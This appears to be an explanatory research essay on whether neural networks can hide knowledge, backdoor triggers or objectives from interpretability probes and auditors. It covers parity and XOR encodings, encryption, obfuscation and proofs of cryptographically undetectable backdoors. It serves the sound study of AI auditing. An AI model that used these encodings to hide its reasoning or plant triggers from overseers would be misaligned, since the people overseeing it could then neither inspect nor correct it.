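# Could models hide information from probes and auditors in encodings that are hard to compute?

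## Reading a model's internal state, and what hiding would mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers can record every number along the way, but the numbers are unlabeled, and many AI safety researchers try to work out what they represent. Their usual tool is a probe, a small statistical test fitted to the network's internal state. A probe can fail either because the network doesn't hold the information sought or because it holds the information in a form the probe cannot compute. Cryptography depends on the second possibility. An encrypted letter contains its whole message but is useless to anyone without the key. Results from cryptography, learning theory and experiments on trained networks all bear on whether a network could carry knowledge, a planted trigger or an objective in such a form and still use it.

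### Layers, activations and probes

The calculations come in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies and adds them using coefficients called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers a layer passes on are its activations, and they depend on the input. Researchers picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands, and speak of a "direction" in that space along which some property of the input varies.

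A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes the procedure for image classifiers. The researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, records the activations h at one layer, and fits new coefficients W and b so that softmax(Wh + b), a weighted sum converted into probabilities, matches the labels. The network itself doesn't change. The fitting problem is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck at a false optimum, and a poor result reflects the activations more than luck in the fitting. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that weren't used to fit it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate fell from 99% for a probe on the raw pixels to 31% for one on the last block of layers.

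Researchers report probe results as accuracy or as AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Either number is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews useful comparisons, including a probe on a randomised copy of the network, which often scores surprisingly well. The choice of test data matters at least as much. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests on the language model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99.6% on data like its training data and 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests.

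Auditors use probes because a model's text can mislead, and the activations exist before the text does. Obtaining the activations also takes almost no extra compute, because the model already produces them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a diagnostic technique to a safety monitor, with published probes for high-stakes conversations and for deceptive intent. Linear probes often suffice. Across 12 model-dataset combinations, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, never differed from linear ones by more than 0.01 AUROC. These successes do not guarantee that linear probes will always work, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that they do not explain why a deep nonlinear network should be linearly readable at all.

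### Two bits and their XOR

A linear probe can fail with as few as two bits. Suppose a layer stores two bits along perpendicular directions, and a and b are the positions along them, with −1 representing 0 and +1 representing 1. The four combinations are equally common. The probe is meant to read the XOR of the bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

| a | b | XOR | A straight-line rule: predict 1 if a + b < 1 | One hidden layer: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) |
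|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Logistic regression, the standard linear probe for a yes-or-no property, learns nothing from these points. With all coefficients at zero, it gives every point a probability of ½, so its error on each point is ½ minus the label. The slope of the loss with respect to the coefficient on a is the sum of each error times a, which over the four points is −½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. The slopes for b and the constant term are also zero. Because the loss is convex, these zero coefficients are already the best solution, and a fully trained probe still gives every point a probability of ½.

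As the fourth column shows, a straight line picked by hand can do better, getting three of the four points right. No line gets all four, because the weighted sum w₁a + w₂b + c would have to be positive at both points where the bits differ and negative at both points where they agree. Adding the first two conditions gives 2c > 0, and adding the other two gives 2c < 0, a contradiction. Even the 75% accuracy overstates how well the probe separates the classes. Any linear score is symmetric around c within each class, so the probe's AUROC, another common measure, is exactly 0.5 on these points, no better than chance.

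A probe with one hidden layer can compute XOR. Two ReLU units, one computing a − b and the other b − a, add up to 2 when the bits differ and to 0 when they agree, so a threshold at 1 classifies every point correctly. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of university lecture notes, explains the hidden layer as a change of coordinates that lets a straight line separate the two classes. *The XOR Problem*, from the same notes, recounts how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their proof of the limit on single-layer networks in 1969, and how funding agencies read it as a verdict on neural networks in general. Parity extends XOR to many bits and is much harder for a probe.

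Something close to the two-bit case has occurred in a real network. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2, a vision model, to classify birds while applying an erasure method called LEACE to one of its middle layers. The aim was to remove information about whether the picture's background was land or water, and LEACE does this by making the average activations for the two backgrounds equal. A freshly fitted linear probe at that layer scored 0.59 AUROC, but nonlinear probes scored above 0.98, because the background was now encoded in how the activations vary together rather than in their averages. The four XOR points have the same structure, since both classes are centred at the origin and differ only in whether a and b rise together or in opposition. Nobody in this experiment was trying to hide anything, and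 linear probes could read the background again two layers later.

### Information present and information extractable

In the XOR example, the activations fully determine the label, so the mutual information between them (Claude Shannon's measure of how much one quantity reveals about another) is one bit. It would be one bit no matter how awkwardly the activations encoded the label, because mutual information places no limit on the reader's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with intercepted messages. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted texts reveal the enemy's plans, but an analyst who cannot decrypt them learns nothing.

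Their remedy is to name the reader. Let V be the family of predictors that the reader can use, for instance all logistic regressions. (The family must include predictors that ignore the input, so that extra data can never hurt.) Give each predictor a penalty of −log of the probability that it assigned to the correct answer, and take the lowest average penalty that any member of V achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

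Here X stands for the activations, Y for the property, and f[x](y) for the probability that predictor f gives to the true value y after seeing x. The usable information is the improvement that X brings over having no data, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

For the four XOR points, guessing without the activations gives a loss of one bit per example. Logistic regression on the activations also gives a loss of one bit, so the usable information is zero. Networks with one hidden layer can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so for them the usable information is one bit. If V contains every function, the formula reduces to Shannon's measure.

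Under this definition, computation such as decryption or the layers of a network can create information, which Shannon's theory forbids. This explains an apparent paradox that Alain and Bengio point out in the ResNet-50 figures. The picture's class becomes easier to read with depth, even though a late layer cannot contain more Shannon information about the class than the pixels do. Computation can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

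A probing experiment estimates how much information is usable by the family of probes that the researcher chose. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt concludes that it can only give a lower bound on what a network holds, since somebody may find a better way to extract the information. He also imagines a box that takes in hard logic puzzles and stamps each one with a unique serial number. The number identifies the puzzle and so, in Shannon's sense, determines its solution, but it helps nobody solve it. In the same sense, any layer from which one could reconstruct the input contains every fact that follows from the input, including facts that the network never worked out. Hiding is a serious concern only when the network has computed a fact, its later layers use it, and the auditor's probes still cannot read it.

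How hard the auditor tries therefore has to be part of any claim. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitor:

- the original linear probe, reused on the changed network;
- a linear probe fitted afresh at the same layer;
- a nonlinear probe at the same layer;
- a probe at another layer;
- a separate model that looks at the input or output, which shows nothing about what is readable inside the first one.

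With the bird backgrounds, the first two levels failed and the next two succeeded.

### Knowledge, triggers and objectives

Probes are best suited to detecting hidden knowledge, where a network has stored or derived a fact but doesn't reveal it in its output. The auditor collects examples with known answers and checks whether the activations predict those answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes such a check on language models trained to conceal a particular concept. Linear probes could identify from the activations which of five concepts a model was concealing, even when the text was identical or unrelated to the concept. The test was deliberately coarse. Each concept had its own fine-tuned models, so the probes may have detected some other effect of the fine-tuning, but the result does show that activations can contain information that is missing from the output.

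A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on particular inputs and work normally elsewhere. A trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. The rule that decides what counts as a trigger is in the weights. On ordinary inputs, the activations may reflect only that the rule did not apply, and an auditor who has never seen a trigger has no positive examples for fitting a probe. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) separates the tasks of detecting that a backdoor exists, eliciting a single trigger, and reconstructing the rule. An auditor might manage one and fail at another, for example by noticing that somebody has tampered with a model but never finding a trigger.

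Objectives are harder to identify because they depend on what drives the model's choices, and a model can represent a concept without acting on it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening system, which may represent an applicant's gender without using it in the score. Their experiments concern picture backgrounds, flattery and cheating on tasks, but the same distinction applies directly to hidden goals. A high probe score shows only that the model encodes a concept. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes learned to predict a property that had been useless for the model's own task. A model's dependence on a concept might therefore be concealed even when the concept itself is perfectly readable. To find an objective, the auditor has to alter the concept in the activations and watch whether the output changes.

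### Access and computing time

All of this assumes that the auditor can see the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and look at outputs, so they can't use probes and have to search for a rare trigger by guessing among an enormous number of inputs. With white-box access, the auditor has the complete weights and all activations, and can also compute gradients, intervene in the calculation or train the model further. Grey-box access covers partial arrangements in between. The paper uses a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to information about how the developer built the model, such as training data and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should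 be the minimum for any audit, and notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data.

That last detail matters for proofs, because the term "white-box" alone doesn't specify what the auditor has. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives its strongest detector the whole network and the training data. Kaneko's defender has the weights, every system prompt and a public description of the training procedure.

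The auditor's other limit is computing time. Theorists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the problem size n, for instance as n³. For n = 100, that is a million steps. Searching all 2ⁿ combinations of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰ steps, more than any foreseeable computer could finish. An auditor with unlimited time could try every key, so cryptographic guarantees apply only to efficient auditors.

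Computational undetectability builds on this. Take an honest training procedure and a tampered one, and let a test A receive a model from one of them and answer 0 or 1. The tampering is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

| Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(tampered model) = 1] |

is negligible, which means that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other such fraction as n grows. Goldwasser and colleagues speak of black-box undetectability when the test may only query the model, and of white-box undetectability when it receives the full description. Both are statements about growth. They do not say how large a particular network must be before detection becomes impractical, and the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved.

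Being unreadable is also different from being undetectable. Anyone can recognise an encrypted file as encrypted and still be unable to read it. An auditor who finds an unreadable region in a model at least has grounds for suspicion, which they wouldn't have if the hidden information were undetectable.

Unlike an encrypted file, a network that uses the information it hides must have later layers that respond to that information. Those layers run efficiently, and a white-box auditor has a copy of them. The auditor may still not know what the response means or which input would trigger it. The question is therefore how much access and computing time an auditor could have and still be unable to read an encoding that the model uses.

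## Encodings that are hard to read: parity, encryption and obfuscated programs

A linear probe cannot read the XOR of two bits, but a slightly larger probe can. Harder encodings can keep information from better-equipped auditors. Probes that learn by gradient descent cannot read parity over many bits, and no efficient reader can read encrypted information without the key. Program obfuscation is designed to hide information even from a reader who has the whole program, including the key inside it.

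### Parity of many bits

Suppose a layer stores k independent random bits, each along its own direction, and the hidden value is their parity, meaning whether their sum is odd or even. Any k − 1 of the bits carry zero Shannon information about the parity, because whatever their values, the remaining bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which makes the sum equally likely to be odd or even. An auditor who has identified nine of ten relevant bits therefore gets no sign of being close to the hidden value.

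A weighted sum of all the bits does a little better than chance. For k = 10, one such rule predicts "even" when at most four bits are 1 and "odd" otherwise. Of the patterns with at most four ones, 256 are even and 130 are odd. Of the rest, 382 are odd and 256 are even. The rule is therefore right on 256 + 382 = 638 of the 1,024 patterns, or 62%.

No other weighted sum beats this. To see why, sort the patterns into pairs that differ only in one chosen bit. The two members of a pair have opposite parity, so a rule that makes the same prediction for both gets exactly one of them right. Only pairs on which the prediction changes can lift the accuracy above one half. Raising a given bit always pushes a weighted sum in the same direction, and this limits how many such pairs a linear rule can have across all k bits. A threshold near the middle has the most, which gives a best possible accuracy of

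1/2 + C(k − 1, ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋) / 2ᵏ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A probe fitted in the usual way won't find even this small edge. Each single bit is uncorrelated with the parity, so logistic regression gives every example a probability of ½, just as it does for XOR.

An auditor who knows which bits matter can avoid these difficulties. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay on why neural networks fail to learn parities, notes that a small network built by hand can compute the parity of k known bits by stacking two-bit XORs in roughly log k layers. The task becomes hard when the k bits are an unknown subset of a larger set of n bits. The figures below are for n = 100.

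| k | Best linear accuracy | Possible subsets of 100 bits | Time to try them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 4,950 | under a second |
| 5 | 69% | 75 million | 75 seconds |
| 10 | 62% | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 200 days |
| 20 | 59% | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 17 million years |
| 50 | 56% | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ years |

For k = 10, about 44 labelled examples give the auditor enough information to single out one subset, since each label halves the number of candidates that fit. The hard part is searching for that subset, though a fast computer can do it when k is small.

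### What averages cannot find

Gradient descent has no shortcut through these candidates, because it works with averages. At each step it computes how the error would change with each coefficient, averaged over a batch of examples, and adjusts the coefficients accordingly. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman study an idealised learner of this kind in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. The learner can submit any efficiently computable yes-or-no question about a labelled example, for instance whether the first two bits are equal and the label is 1. It receives only the fraction of all examples for which the answer is yes, to within a tolerance τ. Estimating such a fraction from real data takes about 1/τ² examples.

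For this learner, parities are about as hard to learn as any family of functions can be. If a guessed subset differs from the true one, at least one bit belongs to only one of them. Flipping that bit changes one parity but not the other, so the two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, whether the guess is wrong about one bit or all of them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains the lower bound using the fact that the candidates are uncorrelated with one another. The squares of a question's correlations with all the candidates therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² candidates can have a correlation as large as the tolerance τ. For every other candidate, the learner could receive the same uninformative answer. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, each question tests about a million subsets. Testing all 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets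 of ten of 100 bits would take about 17 million questions, which is feasible, but testing all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of the 100 bits would take about 10²⁴.

This bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies less exactly to actual training, which averages over small batches and so depends partly on individual examples. The essay on subset parity argues that sampling noise still outweighs the tiny part of each update that points towards the right subset, whatever the network's architecture. It offers this as an intuition and leaves the formal proof to the research literature.

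Linear algebra solves the same problem easily. Write the unknown subset as a list of bits s₁, …, sₙ, where sᵢ is 1 if the subset includes bit i and 0 otherwise. Every labelled example is then a linear equation modulo 2. With three bits, suppose the inputs 110 and 011 have parity 1 and 010 has parity 0. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₂ = 0, so the subset consists of the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, solves such systems for any n. About 2n random examples are enough with overwhelming probability, and the work grows as n³, or about a million steps for 100 bits. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives an efficient method that needs fewer than n examples when the subset's size k is small, on the order of n^(1−1/k) log n.

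Gaussian elimination succeeds because it combines individual examples exactly, whereas averaging over them destroys the information this method uses. An auditor could therefore train a large nonlinear probe for weeks, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the information was unreadable. Someone who suspected a parity and knew how to round the activations to the right bits could read it in less than a second.

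### Parity with noise

Elimination breaks down when some of the labels are wrong. Suppose each label is flipped by chance with probability η. Blum and colleagues prove that the sum of s labels is then correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

because every label added brings in another chance of error. Solving for one unknown among 100 usually means adding about 50 equations. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum is right only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ more often than a coin toss, far too little to notice.

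The amount of noise matters a great deal. With 1% of labels wrong, a random batch of 100 examples is free of errors 37% of the time, so the auditor can run the elimination on several batches and check each answer on fresh data. With 25% wrong, a batch is free of errors about three times in 10 trillion.

Cryptographers call the noisy problem learning parity with noise. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines it as finding a secret bit string s from samples (a, b). In each sample, a is a random bit string and b is the parity of the bits of a that s selects, flipped with a fixed probability below one half. The learning-parity-with-noise assumption is that no efficient algorithm can do this. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) states the assumption in the form closest to probing, which is that no efficient algorithm, even given as many noisy samples as it can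 process, can reliably produce a classifier that predicts the noiseless parity noticeably better than guessing.

Nobody has proved this assumption, but it has held up for a long time. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, trace the problem to work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s and report almost no progress since then on decoding random codes efficiently. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues collects enough examples to cancel whole blocks of bits by adding only a few examples together. This cuts the running time from about 2ⁿ to 2^O(n/log n), which is still far from polynomial.

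A small hidden subset offers much less protection. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm finds a noisy parity on k of n bits in time n^o(k), so the exponent in the running time of known algorithms grows in proportion to k. This makes the search daunting when k = 50, but not when k = 3. A set of 4,096 bits has about 11 billion subsets of three, and a computer testing a million per second would test them all in a little over three hours.

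The bound on averages is a theorem but restricts only learners that use averages, whereas the noise assumption is a conjecture that would restrict every efficient algorithm that learns from labelled examples. Neither restricts an auditor who reads the weights. A network that uses the parity has to combine the right bits in some later layer, so an auditor who can work out which bits that layer combines has found the subset. Noise doesn't hinder the network much, because the subset is built into its weights and it can take a majority vote over several noisy copies of the value.

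### Encrypted values and the key in the weights

In encryption, a key plays the role of the subset. An encryption scheme uses the key and fresh randomness to turn a message into a ciphertext. Under the standard definition of security, no efficient attacker can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 noticeably better than by guessing, even after seeing encryptions of many messages it chose.

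If the only trace of a value in a layer is a securely encrypted ciphertext, no efficient probe fitted to labelled activations can predict the value. Otherwise, an attacker could fit the same probe to ciphertexts of messages they had chosen and use it to break the encryption. This holds for linear and nonlinear probes, Gaussian elimination, and any other efficient method, including those not yet discovered. More labelled examples don't help, because the definition of security already lets the attacker have as many as they can process.

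In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the ciphertext holds almost no usable information about the value for an efficient reader without the key.

The guarantee has conditions that a neural network might not meet. The encryption has to be randomised, because otherwise a single hidden bit would always become one of two ciphertexts, which a linear probe could tell apart. A network's middle layers usually involve no randomness, so the variation would have to come from the input. The rest of the layer also must not reveal the value. If the hidden value is whether a conversation concerns explosives, the auditor can run a separate classifier on the conversation. Encryption would then hide the fact that the network tracks the topic, but the auditor could still learn the topic.

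The larger difficulty is that if the network decrypts the value to use it, the weights must contain the key or something that does the same job. An auditor who records only the activations at one layer would still have to break the encryption, but a white-box auditor has everything needed to decrypt the value, so the encryption's mathematical guarantee no longer applies to them. The only remaining protection is that the white-box auditor may not know there is a key, or may not recognise it among billions of weights.

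Software companies face the same problem whenever they ship a program with a secret key inside. WhibOx (2024) is a contest in hiding such keys. Coders posted the source code of programs that compute digital signatures with a built-in key, and attackers had until a few weeks after the last submissions to extract the keys. The winning attackers, a team from Germany's federal office for information security and an independent researcher, broke 46 of the entries. The two leading teams also seem to have broken each other's best designs, since each team's score as attackers equals the other's score as designers. A key spread over the weights of a large network might be harder to find than one in a few files of C code. But nothing guarantees that a key protected only by its designer's ingenuity will stay hidden, and skilled attackers with a few months to work found many of the keys in this contest.

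### Obfuscated programs

Program obfuscation is meant to provide that missing guarantee. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but its code is unintelligible. Ideally, white-box access to the rewritten program would be no better than black-box access, because anything an auditor could efficiently compute from the code they could also compute by submitting inputs and looking at outputs.

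Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can make the code of every program reveal no more than querying the program would. They constructed programs that reveal essentially nothing when queried, but whose original source code anyone can efficiently reconstruct from any other program that computes the same function. The proof relies on the fact that someone who has a program's code can feed that code into another program, which is impossible with query access alone. They also constructed encryption schemes that meet the usual definition of security but whose key can be extracted from every program that encrypts with it. If a network used one of these schemes, no arrangement of its weights would keep the key safe. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are contrived, and their results leave open whether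 some weaker form of obfuscation works for every program.

The weaker form that became central to the field is indistinguishability obfuscation. Take any two programs C₀ and C₁ of the same size that give the same output on every input. An efficient procedure iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it preserves what each program does and if, for every efficient test A, the difference

| Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1] |

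is negligible. In other words, nobody can tell which of the two equivalent programs the obfuscated version came from.

On its face, the indistinguishability requirement doesn't guarantee that anything stays secret. An obfuscator with unlimited time could replace each program with the smallest program that behaves the same way, choosing the alphabetically first if there are several. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts, this satisfies the requirement perfectly, because equivalent programs of the same size all become identical. The resulting program might still be short and readable.

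Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) showed in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that a program obfuscated with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator reveals only what can be efficiently computed from every other program of similar size with the same behaviour. Suppose a program compares its input with a password stored in plain text. An equivalent program could store only a scrambled version of the password, produced by a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and scramble each input before comparing. If the password is safe in the second program, it is also safe in an obfuscated copy of the first, provided the two programs were the same size before obfuscation. If every equivalent program reveals a fact, the obfuscated program reveals it too.

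Obfuscation doesn't change a program's outputs, so an auditor can still see any misbehaviour on the inputs they try. It can hide how the program computes those outputs, and it can hide code that never affects them. But obfuscation alone doesn't make a model with a backdoor look like a clean one, because the definition covers only programs that give the same output on every input, and these two models differ on some input. Proving that a backdoor is undetectable also requires an argument that such an input is hard to find.

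For years, researchers were unsure whether indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Most early constructions relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and researchers later broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai derived indistinguishability obfuscation from four assumptions about problems that cryptographers already used elsewhere. One is a version of learning parity with noise that replaces bits with numbers modulo a large prime. All four problems must resist attackers with more than polynomial time, which is a stronger requirement than usual. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator secure against auditors with unlimited computing power, even for a very simple class of programs, would overturn a standard belief in complexity theory.

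The other obstacle is that obfuscation makes programs much larger and slower. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed the theoretical result but called it "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews a line of earlier constructions that expanded a program of size s to roughly s^10.92, which later work reduced to s⁵. Even at s⁵, a program of a million elementary operations would grow to about 10³⁰ operations.

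More recent theoretical work addresses the size problem. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, considers programs that are mostly public and contain only a small secret part, as would be natural for a large model with one hidden component. For pairs of programs whose equivalence has a suitable formal proof, it gives an obfuscation whose size depends on the secret part and not on the public part. Working software is far behind this theory. In 2026, the project page for PSE's *Machina iO*, which aims to build practical obfuscation, listed its roadmap as 10% complete. Its goal for the year was to handle programs that take inputs of 64 bits or more, while a language model's input is many thousands of bits long.

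### Does a network have to decode what it uses?

The main reason to doubt that such hiding could work is that a network can't use a value that its own layers can't read. If a hidden value changes the output, the layers after the hiding place compute that change, so a reader exists that is no larger than the rest of the network. Those layers may well make the value easy to read along the way, as happened with the bird backgrounds, which linear probes could read again two layers after the erasure. A classifier or language model computes its output scores as weighted sums of the last layer's activations, so a linear rule must be able to recover the model's decision from that layer.

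This is a good argument for probing every layer. It works well when the network fully decodes a value and uses it on ordinary inputs. If a middle layer held an encrypted fact and the next few layers decrypted it, a probe on the decrypted copy would succeed without the auditor having to find the key.

But the output may depend on only a small part of what the network holds. A model could store a long number and use it only to check whether the input contains the same number. On almost every input the check fails, and the later layers carry only the fact that there was no match. The auditor has a complete copy of the checking layers and can run them at will, but each run tests only one guess.

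Knowing that a reader exists also gives little help in finding it. For a parity on an unknown subset of bits, the right reader is one of an enormous number of equally plausible tiny networks. The definition of usable information leaves out this difficulty because it uses the best predictor in a family, regardless of how anyone would find it. A family of all small networks includes the one with the right subset built in, so the parity is fully usable by this definition. So is a ciphertext, once the family includes a decryption program with the right key. Xu and colleagues suggest searching the family by gradient descent in practice. That is often reasonable, but it fails on parity, where the measured value can be near zero when the defined value is one bit.

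An auditor with the weights starts from a much better position than one with only examples, because the weights include the part of the model that decodes the hidden information. The auditor can trace which activations affect the output and which weights combine them. This may be enough for a plain parity, but for an encrypted value the auditor has to recognise a decryption step in a mass of unlabelled arithmetic. No one has proved whether this is hard or easy.

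A network might even use encrypted information without decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate directly with ciphertexts. Given encryptions of two bits, it can produce an encryption of their AND, their XOR, or any other function of them without the secret key. Repeating such steps can carry out any calculation while keeping every intermediate result encrypted. If a network worked this way, probing later layers would reveal only more ciphertexts.

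A network that computes on homomorphically encrypted values must decrypt the final result to produce readable output, and the same key decrypts all the intermediate results. Homomorphic encryption therefore removes an easy target for probes, the plain copy of the value in a later layer, but leaves the key in the weights. The network could do without the key only if its output stayed encrypted for an outside reader who had the key, and output that was meaningless to everyone else would itself be conspicuous.

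Obfuscation would also hide the key. Barak and colleagues describe a program that decrypts two bits, applies an operation and encrypts the result. Its owner publishes only an obfuscated version, so others can run it without learning the key. An obfuscated component of a model could likewise decrypt a value, use it and output only the result. Nobody could efficiently follow the decryption inside the component, so probing its intermediate steps would be useless. This requires an obfuscator that protects the key in that particular program, which the general definition doesn't ensure, and it has all the computational overhead of present constructions. Even then, an auditor could run the component on any input, and could stop a secret from affecting the model by removing the component.

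## Proofs that some planted triggers cannot be detected

A network that decrypts a hidden value must store the key in its weights, where a white-box auditor might find it. A network that only has to recognise a trigger can avoid this weakness, because it can use cryptography to check a secret without being able to produce it. Goldwasser and colleagues used this fact and the difficulty of telling subtly patterned random numbers from ordinary ones to prove that a dishonest trainer can deliver a model with a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect.

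Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but it has no similar test for whether the company has kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The company could sell this service to applicants.

### Defining an undetectable backdoor

The definitions start from an honest training procedure, called Train, that the client has asked for. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. One of them, Backdoor, takes Train's place and produces a classifier h̃, which answers −1 or +1, together with a secret key. The other, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

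‖x − x′‖ ≤ r and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and r is a fixed limit on it. The trigger is whatever distinguishes x′ from x.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell models produced by Backdoor from models produced by Train, for any distribution of the training data. This definition has black-box and white-box versions, and a weaker version for auditors who see only averages, such as the error rate on a test set.

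An auditor can measure accuracy, so an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged, and inputs that carry the trigger must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The definition is also relative to the training procedure, Train, so a model that is indistinguishable from the products of one procedure might be distinguishable from those of another.

Suppose a training method produces only robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input can flip their answers. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in classifiers trained this way, they can make a model that looks just as robust to every efficient test, even though a small change can flip its answer on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore see their theorems as a serious obstacle to certifying that a finished model is robust.

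### Any model, against a black-box auditor

The most general of the 2022 theorems shows that every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography requires them.

The proof relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can attach a string of bits, called a signature, to any message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. A model that responds to signatures needs to contain only the public key, so an auditor who extracts everything in the weights still cannot make a trigger.

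Even with the model's complete description, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But a white-box auditor may notice that the model contains a mechanism for checking signatures, because the proof does not show that this mechanism is hidden. The auditor could then reject the model without ever seeing it misbehave. In Kaneko's terms, detecting the backdoor may be easy even though eliciting its trigger is infeasible.

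This backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. The formal definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also request altered versions of as many inputs as it can process. The second attacker must have at most a negligible advantage in finding a new pair of nearby inputs with different answers. In the bank's case, a customer who bought one altered application could not work out how to alter another.

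### Random features, against a white-box auditor

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, and the 2022 proofs cover only two simple kinds of network. One is the random Fourier features method, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Its networks have a single hidden layer and classify an input x by

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The method draws the weights gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

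The dishonest trainer in this theorem tampers only with the random numbers used in training. They run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, and can even hand over the random numbers. No efficient auditor who receives all of this can tell whether the model has a backdoor. A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed code would not rule out a backdoor either, unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

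The hiding depends on a problem called continuous learning with errors, a relative of learning parity with noise. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of normally distributed random numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either each z is pure chance, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

for a secret direction s, a fixed scale γ and a small random error e. The solver has to say which. As with parity, the noise prevents the solver from working out the secret directly.

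Earlier work had proved that this problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use such lattice problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proof covers the hardest lattices as well as typical ones, so a method that detected the backdoor in typical models would also solve the lattice problem for the hardest lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues add that, for closely related problems, learners that can query only averages over the data need more than polynomially many queries, even though a polynomial number of examples contains enough information, a gap that also exists for parity.

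In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) found no difference between honest and backdoored models using standard statistical tests, though they did not try to reproduce the hardness proof. Passing a few standard tests is far weaker evidence of undetectability than a theorem about all efficient tests. They also point to a later proof that gives stronger support for the hardness assumption because it does not need the quantum algorithm used in the original argument.

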